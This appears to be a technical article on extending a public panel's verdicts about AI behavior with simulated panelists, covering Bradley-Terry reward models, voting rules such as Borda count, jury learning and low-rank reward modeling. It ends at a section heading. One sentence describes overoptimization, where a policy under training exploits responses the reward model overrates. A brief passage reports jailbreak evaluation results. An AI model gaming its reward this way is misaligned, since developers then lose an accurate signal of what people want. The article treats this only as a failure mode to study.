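# Extending a Public Panel's Judgments with Simulated Panelists and Learned Models of Its Members

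## Why a panel's judgments need extending, and how it is done

A public panel is a group of people chosen by an AI developer, a research team or a government to reflect a wider public and judge how AI systems behave. Each member judges a set of cases. A case is usually a prompt that somebody might type into a chatbot, along with one or more possible responses. The member's recorded judgment, called a verdict, is that a response is acceptable or that one response is better than another. People cost money and get tired, so a panel can judge only a few dozen cases, or perhaps a few hundred. Training a language model to behave as the panel would like takes verdicts on many thousands.

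Researchers are therefore interested in simulated panelists, which are models that predict the verdict a given member would return on a case that member never saw. Some are scoring models fit to a member's past verdicts, and others are language models instructed or further trained to answer as that member. How far to trust either kind is largely an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from related tasks, not from panels judging AI.

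### Questions with no agreed answer

Many questions people ask a chatbot have a right answer that can be checked without a panel, but "would universal basic income help the us economy?" does not. That prompt was one of roughly a thousand in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a study for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. About 1,000 participants from 19 countries rated what a response should do or avoid, on a scale from −10 to 10. Positive scores went both to a request for arguments on both sides, so that users can draw their own conclusion, and to a request for a clear, one-sided stance instead of a balanced summary. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the things to do include both leaving out religious commentary and explaining the Islamic context. More facts about Senegal would not tell a developer which request to follow. Participants could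 also add criteria that nobody else rated, so a positive score sometimes represents one person's wish.

People also disagree about how a model should answer everyday prompts. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and picked a favorite from four responses to each. The researchers had curated three of the four to differ in values, such as traditional and religious versus secular, or self-expression versus economic and physical security. In every country, people's choices spread widely along both scales. But nearly all the English responses from the 21 language models the team tested were secular and self-expressive, which fit the preferences of only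 41% of people. So a developer that does nothing special about values still releases a model that favors some people's values over others'.

If company staff and the contractors who rate responses for them choose how an AI should behave, their views win by default. This is hard to see because the usual training method, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it, combines conflicting judgments into one score, which fixes the trade-offs between values and hides how they were settled. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) argues for consulting the public because no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which discusses the company's public description of how its models should behave, adds the aim of keeping humanity in control of how that behavior is shaped.

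A representative panel doesn't remove the disagreement. Anthropic, another AI developer, took part in Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this is a kind of majority rule, because the winning principles govern the model even when its user voted against them. A panel that judges cases faces the same objection, though its records at least show who dissented and on what. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers these experiments in public input, finds that companies have explored such input without adopting it in any meaningful way, and sees no strong incentive for them to give up control. Much of what follows therefore describes a method that developers could use but mostly don't yet.

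### From 5,000 verdicts to ten million

Suppose a developer wants a panel's judgment in its training data. A panel of 100 members who each judge 50 cases produces 5,000 verdicts. A training set might hold 100,000 cases, and having the full panel judge all of them would require 10 million verdicts, 2,000 times as many. At one minute per case, each member would work for about 1,670 hours, or 42 forty-hour weeks. In practice the work is slower. Participants in OpenAI's study each handled between 5 and 20 prompts, and for each prompt they ranked four responses, explained their choices and scored a list of criteria.

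Large datasets exist, but they cover many items with few judges each. Zhang and colleagues later published one with 233,319 comparisons, in which ten or more people judged each of about 2,600 sets of responses. Ten judges is a lot for this field, but far fewer than a panel of 100.

A cheaper design sends each training case to only one member. That takes 100,000 verdicts, or 1,000 per member, which a well-paid panel might manage. But nobody learns how the other 99 members would have judged a given case, and on contested cases that is most of the reason to have a panel. The design also assumes that the cases are fixed before training starts. In the common form of training, the model writes new responses at every step, each of which is a new case, and no group of people can rank them fast enough to keep up.

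### How the pipeline works

The pipeline starts with members recording verdicts, most often by choosing the better of two responses. The selection of responses matters because members can't show a preference for something they aren't offered. Zhang and colleagues found that when language models produced sets of four responses in the ordinary way, by repeated random sampling, only 15% of the sets on average contained a response with traditional values. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses that represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. A simulator trained on verdicts about the first kind of set will learn little about what traditional members prefer, however many verdicts they give.

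Next, researchers fit the simulator. The most common kind is a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for better. Members don't supply numbers, though, they supply choices. The standard bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If a member's reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then the probability that this member picks A is

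P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If the scores are 2 and 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. The formula assumes that people make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, which is plausible, and that a single number captures what a person thinks of a response, which is less plausible.

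A computer fits the scores to the recorded choices by calculating a penalty for each choice. If the member in the example picked A, the penalty is −ln(0.73), about 0.31, and if the member picked B, it is −ln(0.27), about 1.31. The computer adjusts the model until the total penalty over all recorded choices is as low as possible. The hope is that the model then also ranks responses correctly on cases outside the record.

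After that, labeling is cheap. Run 100 simulated panelists over 100,000 cases and the 10 million predicted verdicts cost only computing time.

The developer must then combine the predictions on each case into one label, and here arithmetic starts to do politics. Imagine three simulated members whose scores for A exceed those for B by 0.5, 0.5 and −3. Count votes, and A wins two to one. Average the gaps, and B wins. The average may look like a way to respect strong feelings, but a Bradley-Terry gap measures how reliably a person would choose one response over another, and someone can be perfectly reliable about a thing they hardly care about. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, built a pipeline of this type from end to end, with a separate reward model for each person and a formal vote among the models, and found that both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could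 change outcomes substantially. (The annotators in that test were themselves simulated, so it shows what the machinery can do and says little about real people.)

In the last step, the developer trains the AI model, which the field calls the policy. The policy writes a response, the combined label or score serves as its reward, and the training procedure shifts the policy toward responses that earn higher rewards. Freedman's version skips this training. Instead, the policy writes several candidate responses to each user request, the personal reward models rank them, and the user gets the winning response. In both versions, the simulator matters only for its effect on the final responses, a point that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* makes about reward models in general. A simulator can judge most test cases correctly and still steer a policy badly, because a policy under heavy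 training tends to find the responses that the simulator overrates, a failure known as overoptimization.

### Two ways to simulate a member

One family of simulators learns only from the member's recorded verdicts. Fifty verdicts per person are too few to train a separate reward model for each member from scratch, so recent methods pool data across members. Freedman's approach learns a small number of scoring functions from everybody's comparisons, then describes each member by a short list of weights on those functions. A member's reward for a response is the weighted sum of its scores, so adding a new member means estimating only that member's weights. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) had earlier modeled every individual rater in a dataset of toxic comments. Every prediction from these simulators traces back to judgments people gave. For the same reason, they have little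 basis for predicting verdicts on kinds of cases the panel never saw, such as medical advice to teenagers.

The other family starts with a language model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing and uses it to simulate one person. A model given detailed information about a real individual, such as an interview or past answers, is a digital twin. A model given only a profile, such as age, sex and region, is a persona, which represents a type of person rather than a particular member. The two families can overlap. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) further trained six language models on volunteers' choices between pairs of policy proposals. The models learned preferences that party lines alone did not predict, and combining their predictions with a random sample of citizens gave a better estimate of the whole population's preferences than the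 sample alone.

The earlier training that makes a language model useful as a stand-in for panelists may also bias it. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) notes that nearly all work on language models as stand-ins for people uses models already trained on human preferences, and cites evidence that this training narrows their opinions toward those of particular groups. This is a problem for a panel meant to correct the values that a developer's training puts into a model, because the stand-ins for its members may carry the same values.

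### Learned voters before chatbots

The idea of predicting people's votes and then counting the predictions is older than these language models. The early systems are now outdated, but they ran into several of the problems that simulated panels still have.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people who visited Moral Machine, a website that asked whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill its passengers or pedestrians. For each person, the team used a model closely related to Bradley-Terry to learn a set of weights on features of the victims, such as their number, their age and whether they were crossing legally. The team then averaged all the weights into one model that could decide in a split second. The averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models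 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% of the time when there were ten.

Those comparisons are only between models. The researchers pointed out that nobody knew what the 1.3 million people would have chosen on a new dilemma, so the most important test, comparing the system's choices with theirs, was never done. There was also reason to doubt the system's accuracy, because visitors to Moral Machine had given only about 14 comparisons each. In a simulation with artificial voters, learned models picked the right collective winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) used the same data but with one model per country, on the grounds that models of individual respondents were too inaccurate.

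*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) took the opposite approach, studying very few voters closely. The project was with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches surplus food from shops and canteens to organizations that can use it. Twenty-three participants, drawn from staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations, started the study, and 15 finished it. They compared pairs of possible recipients on factors such as travel time, poverty rate and the date of the last donation, and the team fitted a model to each person's choices. For every new donation, the models ranked all possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings by Borda count, which gives the first of m options m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and so on down to zero.

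This time the researchers did check the models against the people. *WeBuildAI* reports how often each participant's model correctly predicted their answers to 50 new comparisons. Accuracy ranged from 56%, barely better than chance, to 94%, and averaged 83% over the 14 people with a reported figure. One participant had a learned model that matched 90% of his answers and a scoring rule he had made himself that matched 76%. He chose the rule to represent him because he thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case answers. The model that better predicts a member's judgments may therefore not be the one the member would choose as a representative.

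In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked, for the same food charity, whether a vote can come out right when many of the predicted ballots contain errors. "Virtual democracy" became the name for the whole approach. They assumed that each predicted ranking is a scrambled copy of the voter's true one, with bigger scrambles exponentially less likely. Under that assumption, they proved that Borda count is robust. If one option truly leads another by a moderate margin in average points, the chance that the predicted ballots reverse the two shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that a large family of rules that follow pairwise majorities is not robust, by constructing an election with clear margins that any such rule would probably get wrong.

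This result supports using simulated panels, but only if the panelists' errors are independent, because the proof multiplies the voters' separate chances of error together. A hundred simulated panelists built on one language model could easily lean the same way on the same case, and a bigger panel would then only make the mistake look more certain. The early systems also had an easier task because, as *Generative Social Choice* (2023) observes, they predicted preferences over a fixed set of alternatives. A food bank can describe a recipient with a handful of numbers, but a chatbot's answer about universal basic income has no such list of features, which is why language models came into use.

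### Where the evidence comes from

Ideally, researchers would hide some of a representative panel's verdicts on AI behavior and measure how well each kind of simulator predicts them. Few studies have done this. Most have tested simulators on other kinds of data, each of which differs from a panel's verdicts in a different way.

Much of the evidence on language models as stand-ins for people comes from opinion surveys and behavioral experiments. Survey respondents might say what they think about abortion, while panelists judge how a chatbot should answer a stranger who brings it up. Someone can hold a firm view on abortion and still want the chatbot to lay out both sides, so a simulator could predict that person's opinion perfectly and get their verdict wrong. Evidence from choices between policy proposals has the same limitation.

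Ratings of toxic comments are a closer match, because raters judge a piece of text and still disagree about it. Gordon and colleagues cite a finding that, on average, over a third of annotators reject any given "toxic" label, even after a correction for careless answers. But the text is a comment someone posted online, so raters don't consider a prompt, compare responses, or decide what a machine ought to do.

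Chatbot preference data, such as the collection from Zhang and colleagues, have the right form, since each person sees a prompt and several responses and chooses one. But the choice usually records which response the person likes, not how they think every chatbot should respond to everyone. Someone who enjoys blunt advice might not want a chatbot to give it to a stranger in distress. Results from such data probably carry over to panels better than survey results do, but this is a guess based on the data's similarity to panel judgments.

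The closest thing to panel verdicts is OpenAI's collection, whose prompts target behavior on which people may reasonably differ. It still isn't a full panel, because participants had to read English, about a third of them lived in the United States, and they judged each case alone, without time to deliberate or to weigh one principle against another. Hitzig and colleagues used the participants' criteria to score new responses to 140 of the prompts, then had 982 people rank those responses. Individual raters preferred the higher-scoring response of a pair a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. Because these scores summarize a crowd rather than imitate any one member, they don't test a simulated panelist, but they do suggest that on contested cases a crowd's ordering is a good deal easier to predict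 than a person's.

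## What to predict: individual verdicts, the spread of opinion, or the majority outcome

A developer who wants to extend a panel has to decide whether the simulator should predict how each member would judge a case, what share of the panel would accept a response, or only whether most members would. A simulator can do well at one of these and badly at another, and a single accuracy figure won't show the difference.

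### The targets and their losses

If each member i of an n-member panel either accepts a response (v_i = 1) or rejects it (v_i = 0), the individual verdicts are the list v_1 to v_n. The spread of opinion is the share who accept, p = (v_1 + ... + v_n) / n, or the share who give each verdict if there are more than two options. The majority outcome is "accept" if p is above one half and "reject" if it is below. You can calculate the spread from the individual verdicts and the majority outcome from the spread, but not the reverse, because the spread omits who gave which verdict and the majority outcome also omits the margin.

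Each target has its own loss, the general name for the penalty that training tries to minimize. For individual verdicts, it is usually the same penalty as in Bradley-Terry fitting, averaged over everyone: −ln(q_i) if member i accepts and −ln(1 − q_i) if not, where q_i is the predicted probability of accepting. For the spread, the simulator gives one predicted share q, and the matching loss is the cross-entropy:

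−[p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

This loss is smallest when q equals p. If 60% of members accept, the loss is 0.67 for a prediction of 60% and 0.78 for a prediction of 80%. Researchers often report total variation distance instead, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real shares. It equals the share of predicted answers that would have to move to another option to match the real shares. For the majority outcome, each case has a single label, and the penalty is −ln of the probability the simulator gave the winning side.

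A model trained on individual verdicts with the names removed learns the spread of opinion. With no information about the members, it has to give all of them the same probability q, and the average individual penalty then equals the cross-entropy formula above. Majority labels carry less information, because a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split produce the same label. With three or more responses, there may be no majority outcome to predict, since one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

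### Same accuracy, different panels

Suppose 60 of 100 members accept a response and 40 reject it. One simulator gets a fifth of the verdicts wrong in each group. Its errors cover 12 of the 60 acceptances and 8 of the 40 rejections, so it predicts 48 + 8 = 56 acceptances and 44 rejections. A second simulator, biased toward acceptance, gets every acceptance right but half of the rejections wrong, so it predicts 60 + 20 = 80 acceptances and 20 rejections.

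Both simulators are right about 80 people out of 100, and both get the majority right. But the scattershot one is only 4 points off the true split, while the yes-leaning one makes a contested response look nearly settled. Two cruder simulators help to show what each measure picks up:

| Simulator | Members predicted correctly | Predicted split | Total variation distance | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
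| Scattershot | 80 | 56–44 | 0.04 | right |
| Yes-leaning | 80 | 80–20 | 0.20 | right |
| Predicts that everyone accepts | 60 | 100–0 | 0.40 | right |
| Deals out 60 acceptances and 40 rejections at random | 52 on average | 60–40 | 0 | right |

The random dealer matches the panel's spread exactly but contains no information about any individual member. All four get the majority right, so a test of majority outcomes on this case couldn't distinguish between them.

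The yes-leaning simulator's result also depended on luck. On a case that 40 members accept and 60 reject, it would misread 30 of the 60, predict a 70–30 split in favor, and get the majority wrong. The scattershot simulator gets the majority right on average, but it overstates disagreement. If it misreads a fraction e of members on each side, it predicts an acceptance share of p + e(1 − 2p), which is always closer to an even split than the true share p. With e at 20%, it predicts a 74–26 split on a response that 90% of members accept, and most of the predicted rejections are misread acceptances.

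Errors like the yes-leaning simulator's occur in practice. In a report for the Pew Research Center, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that synthetic survey respondents tend to make some answers look nearly universal and to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Those were opinion surveys, so it's a guess, though a fairly safe one, that the same would happen with verdicts on AI behavior.

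Much of the error in the example comes from forcing every prediction into a yes or a no. Suppose the developer checks the yes-leaning simulator against real verdicts and finds that members accept only 75% of the time when it predicts acceptance (60 out of 80), and never when it predicts rejection. Counting each predicted acceptance as 0.75 of a vote gives 80 × 0.75 = 60, the true number. The same correction works for the scattershot simulator, where 48 of the 56 predicted acceptances and 12 of the 44 predicted rejections are actually acceptances, which again makes 60. So it's better to add up probabilities than predicted verdicts. But the developer has to measure those rates on cases like the new one, because a simulator that leans toward yes on travel advice may lean toward no on religion.

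### Scattered dissent and a single bloc

Suppose two responses both split the panel 60–40. The first contains a mildly rude joke, and about 40% of every group on the panel rejects it. The second helps somebody plan to leave their religion, and all 40 devout members reject it while nobody else does. The spread and the majority outcome are the same in both cases, and only the individual verdicts differ.

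Even the scattershot simulator, with a fifth of its predictions wrong, would distinguish these cases. For the response about religion, it predicts that 32 of the 40 devout members (80%) and 12 of the other 60 (20%) will reject. For the joke, it predicts 44% rejection in both groups. A developer could get the same information by predicting the spread separately for each group, but only if somebody had thought to ask members about religion. With individual verdicts, a developer can see a bloc without knowing what its members have in common.

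Whether the same members dissent each time matters more as the cases add up. Suppose a panel of 100 splits 60–40 on each of ten cases. If the dissenters are drawn at random each time, the average member is on the losing side in four cases, and a given member has about a 1 in 10,000 chance (0.4 to the tenth power) of losing all ten. If the same bloc dissents every time, 40 people lose all ten and the other 60 never lose. A simulator that predicted the spread perfectly would give the same output in both situations. *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, by Williams, Weeber and colleagues, criticizes existing work on making language models represent populations for mostly matching the answers to each question separately. It proposes also checking whether answers to different questions are correlated as they are among real people.

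### Pooling comparisons is already a vote

The usual training method fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons, without modeling each member individually. Pooling the comparisons this way also determines how members' views are combined. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, the same points system that combined the predicted rankings for the Pittsburgh food charity.

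In this setting, a response's Borda count amounts to its average win rate, which is the share of members who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof. If the model's predicted average win rate for some response differed from the real one, slightly adjusting that response's score would lower the total penalty, so at the best fit the two are equal for every response. Because the predicted average win rate always rises with the score, the scores rank responses in the same order as their real average win rates. (Ernst Zermelo had the underlying identity before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.) The result is exact only with unlimited comparisons, an even sampling of pairs, and a model that can give each response any score. Real reward models have sparse data and must generalize across prompts, so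 they follow Borda only approximately.

Borda and majority rule can pick different winners. For example, a panel compares three responses, A, B and C. Sixty members rank them A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Share preferring it to A | to B | to C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so A wins under majority rule. B has the best average rank, so B wins under Borda. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair gives scores of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. It predicts that 58% of members prefer B to A. In fact 60% prefer A, and the model's training data included that comparison.

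Suppose C is a clumsy rewording of B. Without C, A wins under both rules, because Borda and majority rule are the same when there are only two responses. So whether the policy learns to write A or B could depend on whether somebody included a bad paraphrase. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* treats this as a serious weakness for language models in particular, since responses sampled from a model often include near-duplicates.

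There is a reasonable case for either rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among Borda's failures that it can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head, as it does with A here. But 40 members rank A last, and none rank B last. Borda favors broadly acceptable responses, which is appealing for a model that serves the whole public, though the standard complaint is that this rewards blandness. The trouble with pooling is that developers get Borda without having chosen it.

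Developers can also switch to a different rule without meaning to. If they replace each 60–40 result with a single majority label before training, as is common, the reward model follows the Copeland rule instead. That rule ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win, so A ranks first. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) designs training losses that correspond to different voting rules, so that developers can choose one deliberately. Freedman prefers an explicit vote among members' reward models because people can then audit the rule and argue about it.

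Borda also gives members a reason to misreport their preferences, a problem that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out for annotators. If the 60 members who favor A falsely rank B last, B's average win rate drops from 70% to 40% and A wins. A simulator fit to these tactical verdicts would reproduce the tactic on new cases.

Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, the US aid program for low-income students. Hearing about the grant matters a great deal to the few who need it. Mentioning it does more good on average, but most comparisons favor responses that omit it, so a chatbot trained with a pooled reward model learns to leave it out. The researchers proved that, even with unlimited data, no method can always determine from comparisons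 alone which response has the higher average benefit. This limits individual prediction too, so a panel that wants strength of feeling to count has to ask members about it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, a method that falls between predicting a pooled score and modeling each member. The reward model outputs a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, and it needs no record of who judged the response. They tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged helpfulness in half of the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half, after removing the labels that showed which was which. In one version of the method, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness data and 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness data, but the share fell to 53% with the mixture,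 a sign of hidden disagreement.

The team then scored each response cautiously, near the bottom of its range instead of at the middle. They tried this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary pooled reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts. The best cautious version did so for 13.4%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to know where a panel is split without modeling each member. However, the raters in this dataset were following two different sets of instructions, which probably produces cleaner disagreement than a difference in values does.

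### Predicting the spread within groups

Some researchers predict the spread of opinion directly, usually one demographic group at a time. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* (2025) describes a test of how well language models do this. It comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that collects public input on AI. Each "twin" in the framework represents a group rather than an individual.

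In the test, a language model receives a group's profile and its real answers to some earlier questions. In the organization's example, the group is urban American women aged 18 to 25, of whom 70% found emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable and 40% were neutral about bonds with fictional characters. The model then predicts what percentage of the group would choose each answer to a new question, such as how acceptable it is to form an emotional bond with an AI chatbot. An evaluator compares those percentages with the group's real answers. The framework also covers whether predictions improve when the model gets new information about a group, and whether they are equally good for all groups.

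The questions come from Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project's international consultations about AI, so the subject is closer to a panel's than in most work of this kind. Neither the announcement nor *Democracy and AI*, the organization's review of 2025, reports any scores. The announcement promised a leaderboard, and the review described plans to put the framework into use in 2026. There is also no shared standard for how accurate a model must be to count as representative enough, as eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) observed.

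*SimBench* combined 20 datasets, on subjects from moral decisions to economic choices, into one benchmark for simulating human behavior. The best language model it tested scored 40.80 out of 100. Scores rose with model size, so newer models may well do better. Instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree but worsened them on questions where people are divided. The worse predictions on divided questions are more worrying for panels, because those are the questions a developer most needs a panel for.

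Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared ten surveys from the United States and Canada with the answers three leading models gave as personas from particular groups. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than an estimate that gave every group the survey's overall average.

In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) built a model that predicts a group's answers better than the average does, at least on data similar to its training data. Imam further trained an open language model on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 European countries. For each question, the model predicts how far a group departs from a reference, normally the national result. On 278 questions kept out of training, its average total variation distance from the actual results was 0.0449, compared with 0.0556 for the national figure alone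 and 0.0509 for a simple statistical model that adds each group's typical departure to the national figure. The new model's error was therefore 12% lower than the statistical model's, though in absolute terms this means that 4.5% of answers would have to change to match the actual results, instead of 5.1%.

Nearly all of those questions came from survey series that the model had seen in training. On each of four sets of surveys from outside the main series, its error was higher than the national figure's, for example 0.0508 against 0.0422 in a study of attitudes to migration. General-purpose models did better on new questions. In a sample of 1,000 group results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 had errors of 0.0369 and 0.0331 when given the same inputs, against 0.0468 for Imam's model. Imam's company sells a simulation platform based on the model and has not released its weights or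 named its data sources, so outsiders can't reproduce the results exactly.

The bigger problem for a panel, though, is that Imam's model is given the national answer to a question as a reference and works out how each group differs from it. When a policy writes a new response, nobody knows the panel's overall verdict, which is what the developer wants to find out. Imam also used the model to predict how riders would react to the closure of a metro section. Given a conventional estimate as its reference, the model predicted that 11.8% of affected riders would change their behavior. Without one, it predicted 45%, and its answers barely changed with the length of the delay. The closure hasn't happened yet, so neither figure can be checked, but Imam regards only the first as usable. The errors of 4% or 5% in Imam's study therefore don't show how well a similar model would predict a panel's split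 on an unseen case. The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework sets the more relevant task, because it supplies a group's answers to other questions and withholds everybody's answers to the new one.

### When each target is enough

Predicting the majority outcome is enough when the developer has already decided that the majority rules, each case has two options, and most margins are wide, as when screening out responses that nearly everyone would reject. It is not enough when many cases are close, because a small bias in the simulator then flips the label and the output doesn't show the error.

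Predicting the spread of opinion is enough for any rule that depends only on totals. A developer might require two-thirds support before rewarding a response, or train the policy to present both sides when the panel is evenly split. Borda count can also be computed from the spread, since it needs only the share of members who prefer each response in each pair. A good prediction of the spread can also show which cases are contested enough to send back to real members.

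Individual verdicts are necessary when the decision rule depends on who objects, as with a veto for any group that overwhelmingly rejects a response, or a guarantee that no one loses every time. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest option and transfers its votes, also requires each member's full ranking. Individual predictions can also be reweighted later. If the panel turns out to have too few members over 65, the developer can give their predicted verdicts more weight, which is impossible if the simulator produced only a total.

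That flexibility makes individual verdicts the most useful target, but they are also the hardest to predict, and adding up weak predictions can give a less accurate total than estimating it directly. The scattershot simulator, which predicted 80% of people's verdicts correctly, turned a 90–10 split into 74–26. A developer with only a handful of verdicts per member might do better to predict the spread, though it can't support rules about who loses. One with more data can train on individual verdicts, keep the probabilities, and check both the predictions against each person's verdicts and the sums against real panel splits.

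## Reward models learned from members' recorded judgments

To predict how each member would judge a new case, a developer needs a model of that member, and the most direct source for it is the member's recorded judgments. Methods that learn from such records have worked well on ratings of toxic comments, and very well on artificial people whose preferences the researchers chose. But in the most thorough test so far on choices between chatbot responses, which are closer to what a panel does, modeling each person separately gave no measurable improvement.

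### Jury learning

The 2022 system from Gordon and colleagues is old for this field, but it is still a good demonstration that models of individuals can outperform models of groups. It started from a problem with how researchers score toxicity classifiers. When scored against the majority's labels, a good classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 95% of the time. This drops to 73% when the labels of people outside the majority are also counted, while guessing would give 50%.

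Jury learning predicts a rating from three lists of numbers, called embeddings, which represent the comment's text, the rater's groups (such as gender, race and politics), and the individual rater. The network learns the third list from that person's past ratings, much as a film service learns a viewer's taste. The task is harder than recommending films because nobody has rated the new comment yet.

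A moderator who wants a ruling on a comment specifies the make-up of a jury, for instance six women and six men. The system draws raters who match it, predicts each one's rating and averages the predictions. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of the averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's make-up that would reverse the decision.

A version of the model given only the text predicted individual ratings of unseen comments with an average error of 0.90 points on a five-point scale. Adding the rater's groups cut the error to 0.81, and also identifying the individual rater cut it to 0.61. Group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement, so a method that represents a member by age, sex and region alone may miss most of what a model can learn about how that person rates comments.

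Combined labels were easier to predict, as one would expect if some individual errors cancel, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41 for a conventional classifier. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, they gave non-White raters 2.9 times the representation they had in the dataset, and non-binary raters 31.5 times. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. Modeling raters individually therefore made a practical difference, at least for toxicity.

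### Low-rank reward modeling

Jury learning models the raters already in a dataset. A panel gains and loses members, so a developer also needs an easy way to add someone who has judged only a few cases. The usual method now is low-rank reward modeling, which represents all members with the same few scoring functions and weights them differently for each member. Freedman's pipeline uses this approach, and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describe two versions of it.

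The assumption is that people differ in only a few ways. If φ₁ to φ_K are the shared functions, called basis rewards, and w_i1 to w_iK are member i's weights, then the member's reward for response y to prompt x is

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 φ₁(x, y) + ... + w_iK φ_K(x, y)

and the Bradley-Terry formula applies to it as before. With eight basis rewards, a panel of 100 needs only 800 personal numbers in total.

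Suppose there are two basis rewards. The first rises when a response takes a clear side, and the second rises with the amount of detail. Ana likes a clear stance and has weights of 1 and 0.5. Ben dislikes one and has weights of −1 and 0.5. They compare two answers to the question about universal basic income:

| Response | Takes a side | Detail | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
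| A: argues in favor | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| B: sets out both sides at length | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Ana's gap is 1.5 in favor of A, so the model predicts that she picks A with a probability of 82%. Ben's gap is 2.5 the other way, and his probability of picking A is 8%. Now average their weights, which gives 0 and 0.5. The averaged member is indifferent to the very thing Ana and Ben disagree about, and prefers B merely because it is more detailed. (Real basis rewards don't come with names like these. The computer finds whatever directions best explain the recorded choices, and they may mean nothing to a human reader.)

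When Chloe joins the panel, the developer freezes the basis rewards and estimates only her two weights. Response A scores 2 higher than B on the first basis reward and 1 lower on the second, so if she picks A, 2w₁ − w₂ is probably positive. If she then picks the more detailed of two responses that take the same stance, that suggests w₂ is positive, in which case w₁ must be too. After these two answers, it is unlikely that she judges like Ben.

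In practice people answer inconsistently, so the developer fits the weights by logistic regression, with a penalty on large values. Without the penalty, a few perfectly consistent answers would push the weights toward infinity, because making the model more certain would always improve the fit a little. But the penalty also pulls the weights for people with few verdicts toward a common value.

Shenfeld and colleagues also choose the questions. After each answer, their method finds the comparison for which the remaining plausible weights give the most different predictions, and writes a pair of responses that differ in that direction. They report that 10 to 20 questions are enough. Learning the basis rewards is more delicate, because the method has to estimate them and everyone's weights together, and the result can depend on the starting values. To address this, they start from a rough factorization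 of the table of each person's choices.

Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1. With only the two basis rewards above, the method can't represent Ben's preferences, because a clear stance can never lower a response's score. It would need a third basis reward that rises when a response avoids taking sides. Later versions usually allow negative weights.

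In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) prove limits on the approach's error that depend on the number of raters and the number of training examples. Such limits describe how fast a method approaches the best it can do, but they don't show whether real members differ in ways the basis rewards capture.

### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

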